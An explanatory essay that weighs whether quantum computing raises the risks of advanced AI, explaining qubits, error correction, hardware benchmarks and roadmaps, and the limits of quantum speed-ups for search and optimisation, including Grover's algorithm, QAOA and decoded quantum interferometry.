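# Whether quantum computing changes the risks of advanced AI

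## The question and how quantum computers work

A quantum computer computes by controlling the quantum states of very small physical systems, such as trapped ions, neutral atoms or superconducting circuits. For a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers and calculating how molecules behave, researchers have found quantum algorithms that need far fewer steps than any known method for an ordinary ("classical") computer. For most problems, they have found a modest gain or none. The leading machines from IBM, Google and Quantinuum have roughly 100 to 160 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and the companies plan much larger ones.

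In its strongest form, the worry about quantum computing is that it could increase computing power too suddenly for society to adapt. AI systems have become more capable largely because developers used more computation, and society has coped, so far as it has, because the increases came in steps small enough to notice. Quantum computers may not arrive in small steps. Errors limit them to short calculations today, but once the components are good enough, adding more of them makes the errors fall exponentially, so a machine could go from useless to decisive within a few years. Its owners would then have a compute overhang, a sudden increase in usable computing power that makes known but previously impractical methods practical. An AI developer could train systems that nobody had planned for. A criminal group or a hostile state could read encrypted traffic, move markets or search for a new toxic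 agent, all before regulators, banks and hospitals had adapted. Some writers go further and call quantum computing more dangerous than AI.

The premise about errors is correct, as experiments on real machines now show. But the phrase "computing power" is misleading, because a quantum computer speeds up only the tasks for which somebody has found a quantum algorithm. It would be far too slow to be useful for the rest. By contrast, doubling the speed of a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip on which most AI runs) makes nearly everything it does twice as fast. Whether the worry is justified therefore depends on which particular tasks quantum computers can speed up, and that depends on how they work.

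### Qubits, interference and measurement

An ordinary bit holds 0 or 1. A qubit can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. The weights, called amplitudes, can be positive, negative or complex numbers, and the squared size of each amplitude is the probability of measuring the corresponding value. Measurement yields one definite value and destroys the superposition. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and *n* qubits have 2^*n*.

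Suppose that a test accepts exactly one of the four two-bit strings, say 10, and that a programmer can run the test but cannot look inside it. (Computer scientists call such a subroutine an oracle.) With a classical computer the programmer tries the strings one by one, and needs 2.25 trials on average to be sure of the answer. With a quantum computer the programmer first puts the two qubits into an equal superposition, with amplitude 1/2 on every string, and then runs the test once on that superposition. The test flips the sign of the accepted string:

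| String | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude after the test | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Amplitude after the next step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Measuring the machine at this point would be no better than picking a string at random, even though it has in a sense tried all four. The square of −1/2 equals the square of 1/2, so each string would turn up with probability 1/4.

The next step replaces each amplitude with twice the average of all four, minus the old amplitude. The average is 1/4, so the rejected strings go to 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 and the accepted string goes to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Each new amplitude can also be written as a sum of contributions from the four old ones. For 00 the contributions are −1/4, +1/4, −1/4 and +1/4, which cancel. For 10 all four are +1/4, which add up to 1. Every quantum speed-up comes from this cancelling and reinforcing, which is called interference. A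 measurement now gives 10 with certainty, after a single run of the test.

Measuring a quantum computer returns one string at random, with probabilities set by the amplitudes, so the designer of an algorithm has to find a sequence of steps in which the wrong answers cancel through interference. For most problems, nobody knows a sequence that does this efficiently. News reports tend to leave interference out. Dotson (2026), in *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations*, explains superposition as the property behind "rapid, complex parallel calculations". A reader could easily conclude that a quantum computer tries every answer at once and reads off the best, which no operation can do.

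### Kinds of speed-up

Lov Grover published the procedure above in 1996. Four strings are its best case. On a longer list, each round moves only a little amplitude towards the right answer, so a list of a million entries takes about 785 rounds, compared with half a million trials on average for a classical search. This speed-up is quadratic, meaning that a quantum computer needs about the square root of *N* steps for a search that takes a classical computer *N* steps.

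With an exponential speed-up, the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem on a classical computer but only polynomially on a quantum computer. If the classical computer needs 2^*n* steps and the quantum computer needs *n*³, a problem of size 100 takes about 10^30 steps on the classical computer and a million on the quantum one. Factoring is the famous example, although the number of steps in the best known classical methods grows somewhat more slowly than exponentially.

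A quantum computer may also save memory, with or without saving time. Writing down the full state of 70 qubits takes 2^70 amplitudes, or about nine billion terabytes at eight bytes each. Measuring the qubits returns only 70 bits, so they can't be used to store that much data. But for some tasks a few qubits can replace a very large classical memory, which lets a small device do what would otherwise require a big one, though not necessarily faster. Saving time could let an attack happen sooner, while saving memory mostly changes how much equipment an attacker must own.

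### Errors and logical qubits

Real qubits make frequent errors. Stray heat or a slightly mistimed pulse disturbs an amplitude, and the disturbances accumulate. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) put the limit for a machine that computes directly on its physical qubits (the actual ions, atoms or circuits) at about 1/(2ε) operations, where ε is the chance that a single operation fails. If one operation in a thousand fails, the limit is about 500 operations, while the useful algorithms they examined need hundreds of millions.

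Error correction gets past this limit by spreading one logical qubit over several physical ones. Helper qubits repeatedly check whether groups of data qubits still stand in the right relation to one another, without revealing the encoded value, which a direct measurement would destroy. A classical program, the decoder, then infers from the failed checks which error probably occurred. The difficulty is that more qubits also means more faults. According to the threshold theorem, the extra protection wins if the physical error rate *p* lies below a critical value *p*ₜₕ. The logical error rate then varies as

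(*p* / *p*ₜₕ)^((*d*+1)/2),

where *d*, the code distance, is a measure of how many faults the code can withstand. Each increase of *d* by two divides the logical error rate by *p*ₜₕ/*p*.

Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, measured this on Helios, the 98-qubit trapped-ion processor of their employer, Quantinuum. At distance 3, with 13 physical qubits for one logical qubit, the error rate was 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ per round of checks. It was 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 5, with 37 qubits, and 5 × 10⁻⁶ at distance 7, with 73 qubits. Each step cut the errors about twelvefold. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reported the last figure in November as a "record-low failure rate of just 0.0005%". That figure is based on three failures in 29,000 runs of twenty rounds each, so the true rate could well be anywhere from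 three to nine in a million. Even at the upper end, the exponential fall is clear, and it is the best available evidence for the worried party's premise.

The record, however, is for memory: the team stored a logical qubit, read it out again, and decoded the errors after the runs had finished. When they operated on pairs of logical qubits at distance 5, they found about 7 × 10⁻⁵ errors per two-qubit operation. The same test at distance 7 needs more qubits than Helios has. A month earlier, Quantinuum's researchers had reported, in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026), an error of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ per two-qubit operation on a more compact code with active correction. That was lower than the error for the same operations on unprotected ions, and they achieved it without discarding any failed runs.

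All of these operations belong to a restricted set, the Clifford operations, which a classical computer can simulate efficiently for any number of qubits. To do what a classical computer can't do efficiently, a quantum computer also needs operations from outside this set, usually the T gate, and these are hard to perform safely in the leading codes. The usual solution is to prepare a "magic state" in advance and use it to perform the operation. Each magic state can be used only once, so a long computation needs an enormous number of them.

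*Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor* (Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google made these states on its 105-qubit Willow chip. The team put a rough magic state into a small code, repeatedly measured whether it pointed in the required direction, and abandoned any attempt that failed a check. The error fell about fortyfold, to roughly 10⁻⁴, and about 8% of the attempts survived. *Google's Quantum Computer Just Achieved a Major Breakthrough With 'Magic States'* (Starr, 2026) covered the work when *Science* published it in October 2026. Cultivation is a real advance in efficiency, because the older method, distillation, uses up many imperfect states to produce a few good ones. But the paper puts the error needed at between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ for some quantum simulations and optimisation, and at about 10⁻¹⁰ for factoring a large encryption key. And when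 the team moved a cultivated state into the larger type of code that a working machine would use, that code's errors outweighed the improvement.

### How slow a quantum computer is

Error correction takes extra time as well as extra qubits. A logical operation has to fit in with the rounds of checks, and a T gate can't be applied until a magic state is ready. Many algorithms also need rotations by arbitrary angles. Proctor and colleagues expect an error-corrected machine to build each rotation from dozens of T gates or similar operations, each of which takes tens or hundreds of physical operations.

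Several machines ran one family of random circuits. A machine's score is the number of operations in the largest circuit it completes with at least 61% of the intended effect surviving the noise. Only circuits within a range of shapes typical of useful algorithms count toward the score. A machine's rate is the number of operations it performs per second, adjusted for the repetitions that noise makes necessary.

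| Machine | Largest successful circuit (operations) | Qubits in that circuit | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 216 | 6 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 204 | 6 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum Helios, physical qubits | 1,504 | 16 | 303 |
| Quantinuum Helios, logical qubits | 40 | 4 | 4.9 |

Several of the authors work for Quantinuum, whose machines did best on size. Even so, they report poor results for current error correction, which made Helios about sixty times slower and cut its largest circuit from 1,504 operations to 40. They chose a simple code, and they expect better ones to outperform the hardware without error correction before long.

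A single Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used for AI, performs on the order of 10^15 low-precision additions and multiplications a second. That is fifty million times Willow's rate and about 200 trillion times the rate of Helios with logical qubits. The units differ, since imitating one quantum operation on many qubits can take a great deal of arithmetic. Even so, a quantum computer's steps are so much slower that it can outperform a GPU only by needing far fewer of them.

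Suppose an error-corrected quantum computer performs 5,700 operations a second, the rate that Proctor and colleagues calculate for factoring a 2,048-bit key in five days. If it has a quadratic speed-up on a task, and each step counts as one operation on either machine, it beats a classical computer only when the task takes longer than *R*/*r*² seconds, where *R* is the classical rate and *r* is the quantum rate. That threshold is about a year against one H100 GPU and about a thousand years against a thousand of them. The estimate is crude and depends heavily on *r*. A quantum computer ten times faster would catch up with the single GPU in under four days. An exponential speed-up makes up for slow operations much more easily. If every extra bit of problem size doubles the classical running time, forty extra bits more than offset a hundred-billion-fold disadvantage in speed.

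### The claim of advantage from IBM and Chicago

On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a computation "beyond the practical reach of classical computers". IBM says its processor ran 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes. The task, drawing samples from the output of a random-looking circuit, is useful only as a test of computing power. The researchers aimed to make such a test trustworthy by building in checks that catch errors and put a lower bound on how accurately the machine ran.

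In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) reproduced the circuit on GPUs in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. Because the qubits formed an open line, they could work along the line instead of forward in time. This reduced the largest object they had to hold in memory to 256 gibibytes, 1/256 of IBM's estimate. On 256 Nvidia H100s, they calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 of IBM's published outputs in 37.3 minutes. They project that generating samples of the same quality as IBM's would take 10.6 minutes on the same GPUs, compared with 16.1 minutes on the quantum processor. One of the three researchers works for Nvidia, but the calculation also confirmed that IBM's machine had performed about as faithfully as IBM said.

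The original team then joined the ends of the line into a ring. Their revised paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), describes a circuit with 64 qubits, 73 layers and 314 T gates. They collected 1,389 samples from it in 14.5 minutes, with a fidelity of at least 0.349 (a perfect run would have 1). Manabe and colleagues, who are now co-authors, judge that their method could not feasibly simulate this circuit. The claim of advantage therefore stands for now against the algorithms that people have tried, though the paper does not rule out faster simulations.

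The 64 logical qubits are encoded in just 76 physical ones, with twelve helpers. An encoding this thin detects errors but does not correct them, so the team discards any run in which a check fails. In their fidelity measurements, about one run in 2,600 survived. The experiment is convincing, but as Martiel and colleagues acknowledge, the method cannot scale indefinitely, because longer computations leave fewer clean runs. The Helios code, by contrast, uses 73 physical qubits for a single logical one and keeps every run. A headline figure of "70 logical qubits" therefore does not measure progress towards a machine that could run a long algorithm.

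### Roadmaps and deliveries

IBM has the most detailed public plan. In June 2025 it promised a test chip called Loon for that year, a first module combining quantum memory with logic (Kookaburra) for 2026, two linked modules (Cockatoo) for 2027, and a full error-corrected machine, Starling, for 2029 (IBM, 2025). Starling is designed to run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits, according to Ars Technica's *IBM is now detailing what its first quantum compute system will look* (2025). Loon appeared on schedule. In August 2026 IBM joined and cooled two refrigeration modules of the kind Starling will need, and it still gives 2029 as Starling's date (IBM, 2026).

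A separate line of IBM processors, Nighthawk, works without full error correction. The version delivered in September 2026 has 120 programmable qubits, and IBM says it supports more than 7,500 operations, a looser count than the benchmark's. In November, IBM changed its plan for 2027. Instead of linking nine 120-qubit chips, for 1,080 qubits in all, it now plans to link two 520-qubit chips, according to *IBM expands quantum roadmap with 520-qubit Nighthawk processor* (Ramesh, 2026). The total hardly changes, but the new plan is a smaller test of linking chips, which Starling also depends on. Each new chip contains 2,034 physical qubits, most of them there to support the 520 that a user can program. At the event where it announced the change, IBM also set a goal of showing an effect on industry by 2028. Vellante thinks such effects are "still years away" (*IBM Quantum and the race to make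 scientific advantage useful to industry*, 2026).

Google has given fewer dates for its milestones. Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* lists Willow's below-threshold error correction in 2024 and the magic-state result as delivered. Google has also announced plans for a logical qubit that fails once in a million steps and a machine with a million physical qubits, but it has delivered neither and given no date for either. Across 21 companies, the tracker counts 27 milestones delivered, 21 outstanding and two that slipped. That is a respectable record, though some of the deliveries are supported only by the companies' own claims, and the outstanding milestones include the hardest ones.

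Proctor and colleagues estimate that a standard chemistry problem, calculating an energy level of the iron–molybdenum cluster that bacteria use to fix nitrogen, would require 1,459 logical qubits and a benchmark score of 3.4 × 10⁸. The best score they measured on bare physical qubits was about 1,500, roughly five orders of magnitude lower. Factoring a large key has similar requirements. Even if Starling arrives on time and works as described, it would have too few logical qubits for either problem. At the rate of improvement since 2018, machines would reach the required scores between 2050 and 2070. Some roadmaps schedule them for the early 2030s, which would need progress about four times as fast. The slower forecast is only limited reassurance, because it extrapolates from machines without error correction, and error correction is meant to break that trend. It hasn't done so yet. When it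 does, outsiders should be able to see it, because an error-corrected machine will beat every uncorrected one on a benchmark of this kind, at a score still far below what the dangerous applications need.

### A test in five parts

The same five questions apply to each way quantum computing could make AI, or people who use AI, more dangerous. A clear "no" to any of the first four rules out that possibility for now. The fifth is whether a possibility that remains would make the world less safe.

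1. Is there an algorithm with an advantage on this task? Somebody must have found one, and the comparison must be with the best classical method. The size of the advantage matters too, since slow hardware can use up a quadratic gain entirely.

2. Does the advantage hold end to end? An algorithm may be fast in the middle and slow at the edges. The count has to include loading ordinary data into a quantum state, correcting errors, and reading out an answer when each run yields only a handful of bits.

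3. Can foreseeable hardware run it? The algorithm needs some number of logical qubits, operations and days. One can set these beside the machines that exist and beside those, like Starling, that a company has described in detail and dated.

4. Is computation what now limits the harm? Someone who already has a workable design for a poison, and lacks the ingredients or the skill to make it, gains nothing from a faster computer.

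5. Would attackers gain before defenders? Both sides can use a new machine, but seldom on equal terms. The first ones will be expensive, few and in the hands of companies and governments, which favours defenders. On the other hand, a defence that takes a decade to install has to start well before the attack is possible, and an attacker who stores encrypted messages today can wait.

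## Search and optimisation

Training an AI model is a search for weights that make its errors small, planning is a search for actions that reach a goal, and choosing an investment portfolio is also a search. Lov Grover's quantum algorithm applies to nearly all such searches, because it needs only a way to test a candidate answer. An enormous speedup across all of them would justify most of the worry about quantum computers, but the speedup from Grover's algorithm is only quadratic and may bring no benefit on slow hardware.

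### Grover's algorithm on a long list

In the four-string example, a single round of the algorithm gave the answer with certainty. The test flipped the sign of the right entry's amplitude, then an averaging step enlarged that amplitude and shrank the others. On a list of *N* entries with one right answer, every amplitude starts at 1/√*N*, and the computer has to repeat the round about (π/4)√*N* times before measuring.

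With a million entries, every amplitude starts at 0.001. The test changes the right entry's amplitude to −0.001. This hardly moves the average, so the averaging step raises that amplitude to about 0.003 and lowers the others very slightly. The next round raises it to about 0.005. The amplitude grows steadily at first, and the chance of measuring the right entry is the square of its amplitude, so after *k* early rounds that chance is about 4*k*²/*N*. The quadratic speed-up comes from the difference between this and classical search, where the chance of having found the entry after *k* trials is only *k*/*N*.

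The exact amplitude of the right answer after *k* rounds is sin((2*k*+1)θ), where sin θ = 1/√*N*. It reaches 1 when (2*k*+1)θ = π/2, which for a long list means *k* ≈ (π/4)√*N*. The earlier figure of 785 rounds for a million entries comes from this formula. Further rounds reduce the chance of measuring the right answer, which is back near zero after 1,570 rounds in total. If the list holds *M* right answers, the number of rounds needed falls to about (π/4)√(*N*/*M*).

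Experiments are still very small. *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025) describes a search among eight entries, two of which were correct. A classical search that allows one test and then a guess succeeds at most 46% of the time. The quantum search succeeded in 76% of runs on unprotected qubits. In simulations of error-protected qubits with the machine's current noise, it succeeded about 40% of the time, which is worse than the classical method.

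Noise is also a problem in principle. Earlier proofs showed that a constant error rate per query (one run of the test) destroys Grover's advantage. *Oracle Distillation* (2026) describes an exception for errors that are rare enough and local, meaning that they affect individual qubits rather than the whole machine at once. In that case, a purification protocol finds the answer with roughly *N*^(1/2+γ) queries, where γ shrinks towards zero as the error rate falls.

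### Why no quantum algorithm does better

No quantum algorithm can improve on the square-root speedup for unstructured search. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) credit the proof of this limit to Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani.

A quantum algorithm that searches a list of *N* entries, any of which could be the right answer, needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as √*N*. Suppose the algorithm makes *T* queries and is first run on a list with no right answer. At each query the machine's amplitude is spread over the entries, and the squares of those amplitudes add up to at most 1. If one entry, *x*, is then made the right answer, each query changes the machine's state by at most twice the amplitude on *x* at that query in the first run. The algorithm can detect *x* only if these changes add up to some fixed amount, so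 the amplitudes on *x*, summed over the *T* queries, must come to at least a constant *c*. Their squares must then sum to at least *c*²/*T*. The same holds for each of the *N* entries, so the squares for all the entries sum to at least *Nc*²/*T*. That total can't exceed *T*, because each query adds at most 1 to it. Hence *T*² ≥ *c*²*N*, so *T* is at least *c*√*N*.

Christof Zalka proved in 1999 that even the factor π/4 is the best possible. These proofs assume that the algorithm can only run the test and can't exploit how the test works. A faster quantum algorithm for a particular problem therefore has to exploit that problem's structure.

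### When a quadratic speed-up pays

The rough break-even rule given earlier, *R*/*r*², becomes more precise for Grover's algorithm once it includes the factor π/4. Let *t*_q be the time for one quantum query and *t*_c the time for one classical query. A quantum search takes (π/4)√*N* · *t*_q, and a classical search through the whole list takes *N* · *t*_c. These are equal when √*N* = (π/4) *t*_q/*t*_c, and at that point both searches take

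*T* = (π/4)² *t*_q² / *t*_c.

The classical computer wins every search shorter than this.

If *t*_q is 10 milliseconds, enough for 57 operations at the earlier rate of 5,700 a second, and *t*_c is 1 nanosecond, the break-even time is about 17 hours, for a list of some 6 × 10¹³ entries. But a classical search is easy to speed up by dividing the list among many processors. With 10,000 of them, the effective *t*_c falls by a factor of 10,000 and the break-even time rises to about 20 years. (A classical search finds the answer halfway through the list on average, which doubles both break-even times.) Adding quantum computers helps much less. If *P* of them divide the list, each still needs about √(*N*/*P*) queries, so a hundred machines are only ten times as fast as one.

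A more complicated test lengthens the break-even time. If the test takes *G* times as many operations on both machines, both query times grow by a factor of *G*. The quantum time is squared in the formula and then divided by the classical time, so the break-even time also grows by a factor of *G*.

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) made the same calculation without the factor of (π/4)² in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*. All six work for Google's quantum division, so they had little incentive to understate the technology's prospects. They assumed 170 microseconds for a Toffoli gate, the usual building block for ordinary logic on a quantum computer, and a test of only 100 such gates. Under these assumptions, the quantum computer would break even with one processor core after 2.4 hours and with 3,000 processors after about a year.

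Their more realistic example was simulated annealing, a standard classical method that makes random changes to a candidate solution and, over time, accepts fewer changes that make it worse. For a problem with 512 variables, they calculated how long the quantum computer would have to run to overtake the classical method, given speed-ups of different sizes. Only the quadratic row corresponds to a known algorithm for this problem.

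| Speed-up | One classical core | Classical side 1,000 times faster | Classical side 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic (fourth power) | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Faster quantum hardware would help, but it would have to be much faster. For a quadratic speedup over a classical computer with thousandfold parallelism, making Toffoli gates ten times faster cuts the break-even time from 880 years to 8.8 years. Making them a hundred times faster cuts it to 32 days, and a thousand times faster cuts it to 7.7 hours. The team thought this last improvement would probably take a significant breakthrough.

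*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compares a much better hypothetical machine, with 10,000 logical qubits and a gate time of 10 microseconds, with a single classical chip that has as many transistors as Nvidia's A100 GPU. It calculates how complicated the test could be if the quantum computer had to break even within about two weeks. With a quadratic speed-up, the limit is 68 elementary logic operations, or a fifth of one 16-bit multiplication. A cubic speed-up would allow 45,800 such multiplications, and a quartic one 2.8 million. The paper lists "many current machine learning training approaches" among the likely dead ends. The two groups assumed quite different hardware but agree that useful speed-ups will have to be at least cubic or quartic.

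Later work mostly confirms earlier findings. According to *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026), Cade and colleagues kept the exact constants in Grover's algorithm and still found the break-even point far beyond near-term machines. Brehm and Weggemans reached a similar conclusion for lattice sieving, a way of attacking some newer encryption methods.

An estimate from July 2026 is much more favourable. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) compares quantum versions of a random walk, in which a program moves step by step through possible solutions, with a classical walk. Under optimistic hardware assumptions, the best earlier quantum method breaks even after about 1,000 years, and the new one in under a day. The gain comes from exceeding a quadratic speed-up, so it doesn't contradict the earlier analyses, but it weakens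 any claim that quantum optimisation is hopeless. The estimate depends on very fast hardware, and a classical method better than the walk would lengthen the break-even time.

Quantum computers that could do any of this are some way off. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) lists useful optimisation among the tasks that need 10⁹ to 10¹² quantum operations. IBM's Starling, a quantum computer planned for 2029, is designed to run 10⁸.

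### Annealing and QAOA

*Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* (2026) treats Grover's speed-up as the baseline for more sophisticated methods of quantum optimisation. Quantum annealing is the oldest of these. An engineer chooses interactions between qubits so that better answers have lower energy. The qubits start in the lowest-energy state of a simpler set of interactions, which is an equal superposition of all answers, and the machine gradually changes those interactions into the chosen ones. If the change is slow enough, the qubits stay in the lowest-energy state and end in the best answer. The time required depends on the gap between the lowest energy and the next lowest. On hard problems this gap can shrink exponentially as the problem grows, which makes the required time exponentially long.

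The quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA) does something similar on a programmable quantum computer. It alternates between two operations. The first shifts the phase of each answer's amplitude according to how good the answer is, and the second mixes the amplitudes of neighbouring answers. A classical program adjusts the strength of each operation until measurements tend to give good answers.

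There is some evidence that quantum annealing can outperform classical methods. In *Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing* (2025), Munoz-Bauza and Lidar ran a D-Wave annealer with error suppression on problems about magnetic disorder. As the problems grew, the time the annealer needed to come within about 1% of the best answer rose more slowly than the time needed by the leading classical heuristic. However, the problems matched the layout of D-Wave's chip, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody had shown such an advantage for finding the exact optimum. *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (Kramer, Gil-Fuster and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Leng and colleagues that idealised annealing has a more than polynomial advantage on certain problems. The proof applies to an oracle setting, in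 which both the quantum and classical computers can learn about the problem only through queries.

The best evidence for QAOA comes from simulations. Shaydulin and colleagues (2024) simulated it without noise, on up to 40 qubits, for the problem of finding binary sequences that resemble shifted copies of themselves as little as possible. When QAOA was combined with a Grover-type search, its running time grew more slowly with problem size than that of any other known method. Forty qubits is a small range from which to extrapolate to larger problems, and the Grover-type search brings back the break-even problem. Farhi, Gamarnik and Gutmann showed in 2020 that QAOA with few rounds falls short of the best answers on some large random networks, because each output bit depends only on a small part of the network. More rounds remove that obstacle but require better hardware.

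### How DQI turns optimisation into decoding

The most interesting recent candidate is decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), which Stephen Jordan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. A simple problem that illustrates it has *m* equations in *n* unknown bits, each requiring the sum of certain bits to be even or odd. There are more equations than unknowns and no assignment satisfies them all, so the task is to satisfy as many as possible. The score *f*(*x*) of an assignment *x* is the number of satisfied equations minus the number of violated ones.

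Each equation contributes +1 or −1 to the score, and over all the assignments this contribution forms a regular wave. The score is therefore a sum of only *m* waves. Multiplying two of the waves gives another wave, the one that belongs to the sum of the two equations. It follows that any polynomial *P*(*f*) of degree ℓ is a combination of waves, each of which comes from a selection of at most ℓ equations. DQI builds a state in which assignment *x* has amplitude *P*(*f*(*x*)), with *P* chosen to be large where the score is high. Marwaha, Fefferman and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of Decoded Quantum Interferometry*, set out the steps, which are roughly these:

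1. Prepare a superposition of all selections of up to ℓ equations, with suitable weights.
2. Flip the sign of each selection whose right-hand sides add up to an odd number.
3. Add up the left-hand sides of the selected equations and write the sum in a second register. This sum identifies the wave.
4. Erase the selection from the first register, working it out again from the sum alone.
5. Apply a Fourier transform, which turns each sum into its wave. The waves interfere, and a measurement probably gives an assignment with a high score.

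Step 4 is the difficult one. As long as the first register still holds a record of the selection, the waves can't interfere. Recovering the selection from the sum is the same task that a decoder performs in error correction: the selected equations correspond to the faulty bits, and the sum corresponds to the failed checks. If the matching error-correcting code can withstand ℓ errors, only one selection fits each sum. A better decoder allows a larger ℓ, and so a polynomial that favours high scores more strongly. When half of the possible values satisfy each constraint, DQI satisfies on average a fraction

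1/2 + √((ℓ/*m*)(1 − ℓ/*m*))

of them, in the limit of large problems. A random guess satisfies half.

The approach then depends on finding optimisation problems whose matching codes are easy to decode. Jordan and colleagues proposed one called optimal polynomial intersection (OPI). All arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*. Each nonzero number *z* has a list of allowed values, which contains half of all possible values. The task is to find a low-degree polynomial whose value at *z* is on that number's list for as many *z* as possible. The matching code is a Reed–Solomon code, the type that protects data on compact discs, and fast classical decoders for it have existed since the 1960s. The quantum computer runs such a decoder on a superposition.

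*A nearly linear-time Decoded Quantum Interferometry algorithm* (Rosmanis, 2026) works through the case where the polynomial has about *p*/10 coefficients. The best known fast classical method picks *p*/10 of the points, chooses an allowed value at each, and fits a polynomial through them. This satisfies all of those constraints and half of the rest by chance, so the fraction satisfied is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The Reed–Solomon decoder can correct errors in a twentieth of the positions, so the formula for DQI gives a fraction of 0.718. Rosmanis also reduced DQI's running time from roughly *p*³ to almost proportional to *p*, if the computer has a memory it can read in superposition.

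### How far the advantage of DQI extends

The figure of 0.55 is for the best known method, and a better one may exist. Marwaha and colleagues showed that a classical computer can efficiently calculate the probability of any given output of DQI, so the usual arguments that a quantum computation is hard to imitate don't apply to it. Drawing outputs with those probabilities may still be hard for a classical computer.

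Gil-Fuster, Ninio and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate sampling from decoded quantum interferometry via Markov chain Monte Carlo methods*, tried to match DQI with a standard classical sampling technique. They used a version of OPI with about *p*/2 coefficients, on which DQI should satisfy more than 90% of the constraints. Their program matched that score at sizes beyond 150 effective qubits. Its running time grew approximately as 1.1^*n*, where *n* is the number of qubits in DQI's output, so it doubles with about every seven extra qubits. This growth eventually makes the problem impossible for a classical computer, since 1.1⁵⁰⁰ is about 5 × 10²⁰, but DQI's advantage may matter only on very large problems.

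In October 2026, Kramer and colleagues proved that no efficient classical algorithm can match DQI on one variant of OPI. They grouped the points into blocks and made the allowed values random, so that an algorithm could learn about them only by asking an oracle whether a particular value was allowed. At a code rate of 0.3 (roughly, 0.3 polynomial coefficients per point), the simple classical method scores 0.65 and DQI about 0.857. To beat 0.65 by any fixed amount with reasonable probability, a classical algorithm needs more than polynomially many queries, however much it computes between them, because it has no information about a block it hasn't queried, and its value for such a block is allowed half the time.

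The formulas for these two scores give 0.55 and 0.718 at a rate of 0.1, the same as for ordinary OPI. That makes a better classical method for ordinary OPI less likely but doesn't rule one out, because in the ordinary problem an algorithm can inspect the lists of allowed values.

OPI was built to suit DQI. The results are worse for random sparse equations, which each involve a few variables and look more like the constraint problems people meet in practice. *No Exponential Quantum Advantage for Decoded Quantum Interferometry with Local Quantum Decoders* (2026), by Augustino, Chakrabarti and colleagues at the bank JPMorganChase, studies decoders that estimate a symbol from only the qubits near it in the network of equations. The team proved that such local decoders fail beyond a certain threshold, which coincides with a transition physicists already knew from disordered materials. The team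 expects simple classical sampling to work efficiently up to the same threshold. If so, DQI with a local decoder has no exponential advantage in sampling on these problems.

The expectation about classical sampling is a conjecture, but in numerical tests, the best classical method satisfied more equations than the estimated maximum for DQI with a local decoder on all fifteen benchmark families. In a wider comparison, ordinary simulated annealing beat that maximum in all 62 cases with binary variables, in less than four hours on one MacBook Pro. The result does not cover decoders that use the whole code at once, as the Reed–Solomon decoder does, so it is compatible with the proof by Kramer and colleagues. Some efficient nonlocal decoders already exceed the local limit on certain families of random sparse equations, but classical methods that also work on all the equations at once reach about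 the same scores. According to Augustino and colleagues, a better nonlocal decoder could still give an advantage if it also beats those classical methods.

### The need for structure

A theorem proved in November 2026 helps to explain this pattern. In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, Aaronson and Ambainis (2009) had conjectured that if a polynomial *p* of degree *d* in bits always has a value between 0 and 1, and its variance over random inputs is at least ε, then at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. A bit's influence is the average squared change in *p* when that bit flips. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved with the help of an AI model that some bit has an influence of at least (ε/*d*)⁷. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) reached the result by another route in the same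 month.

When a quantum algorithm makes *T* queries to its input and then answers yes or no, the probability of "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the input bits. A classical algorithm can estimate this probability by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit and substituting its value into the polynomial. The total influence of the bits is at most 2*T* at the start and falls with each reading, so the polynomial soon becomes almost constant. For all but a fraction δ of inputs, the classical algorithm estimates the probability to within ε after at most (4*T*)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ readings.

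This bound is polynomial in *T*, so an algorithm that can learn about its input only by querying cannot achieve an exponential speed-up on a yes-or-no question for typical inputs. Known exponential speed-ups avoid this limit by relying on a promise, a guarantee that the input belongs to a rare and special set. Peter Shor's factoring algorithm, for example, relies on a function that repeats at regular intervals, which hardly any functions do. Aaronson (2022), in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*, sums up three decades of experience by saying that such problems need "some unusual property" that lets amplitude gather on an answer nobody knows in advance.

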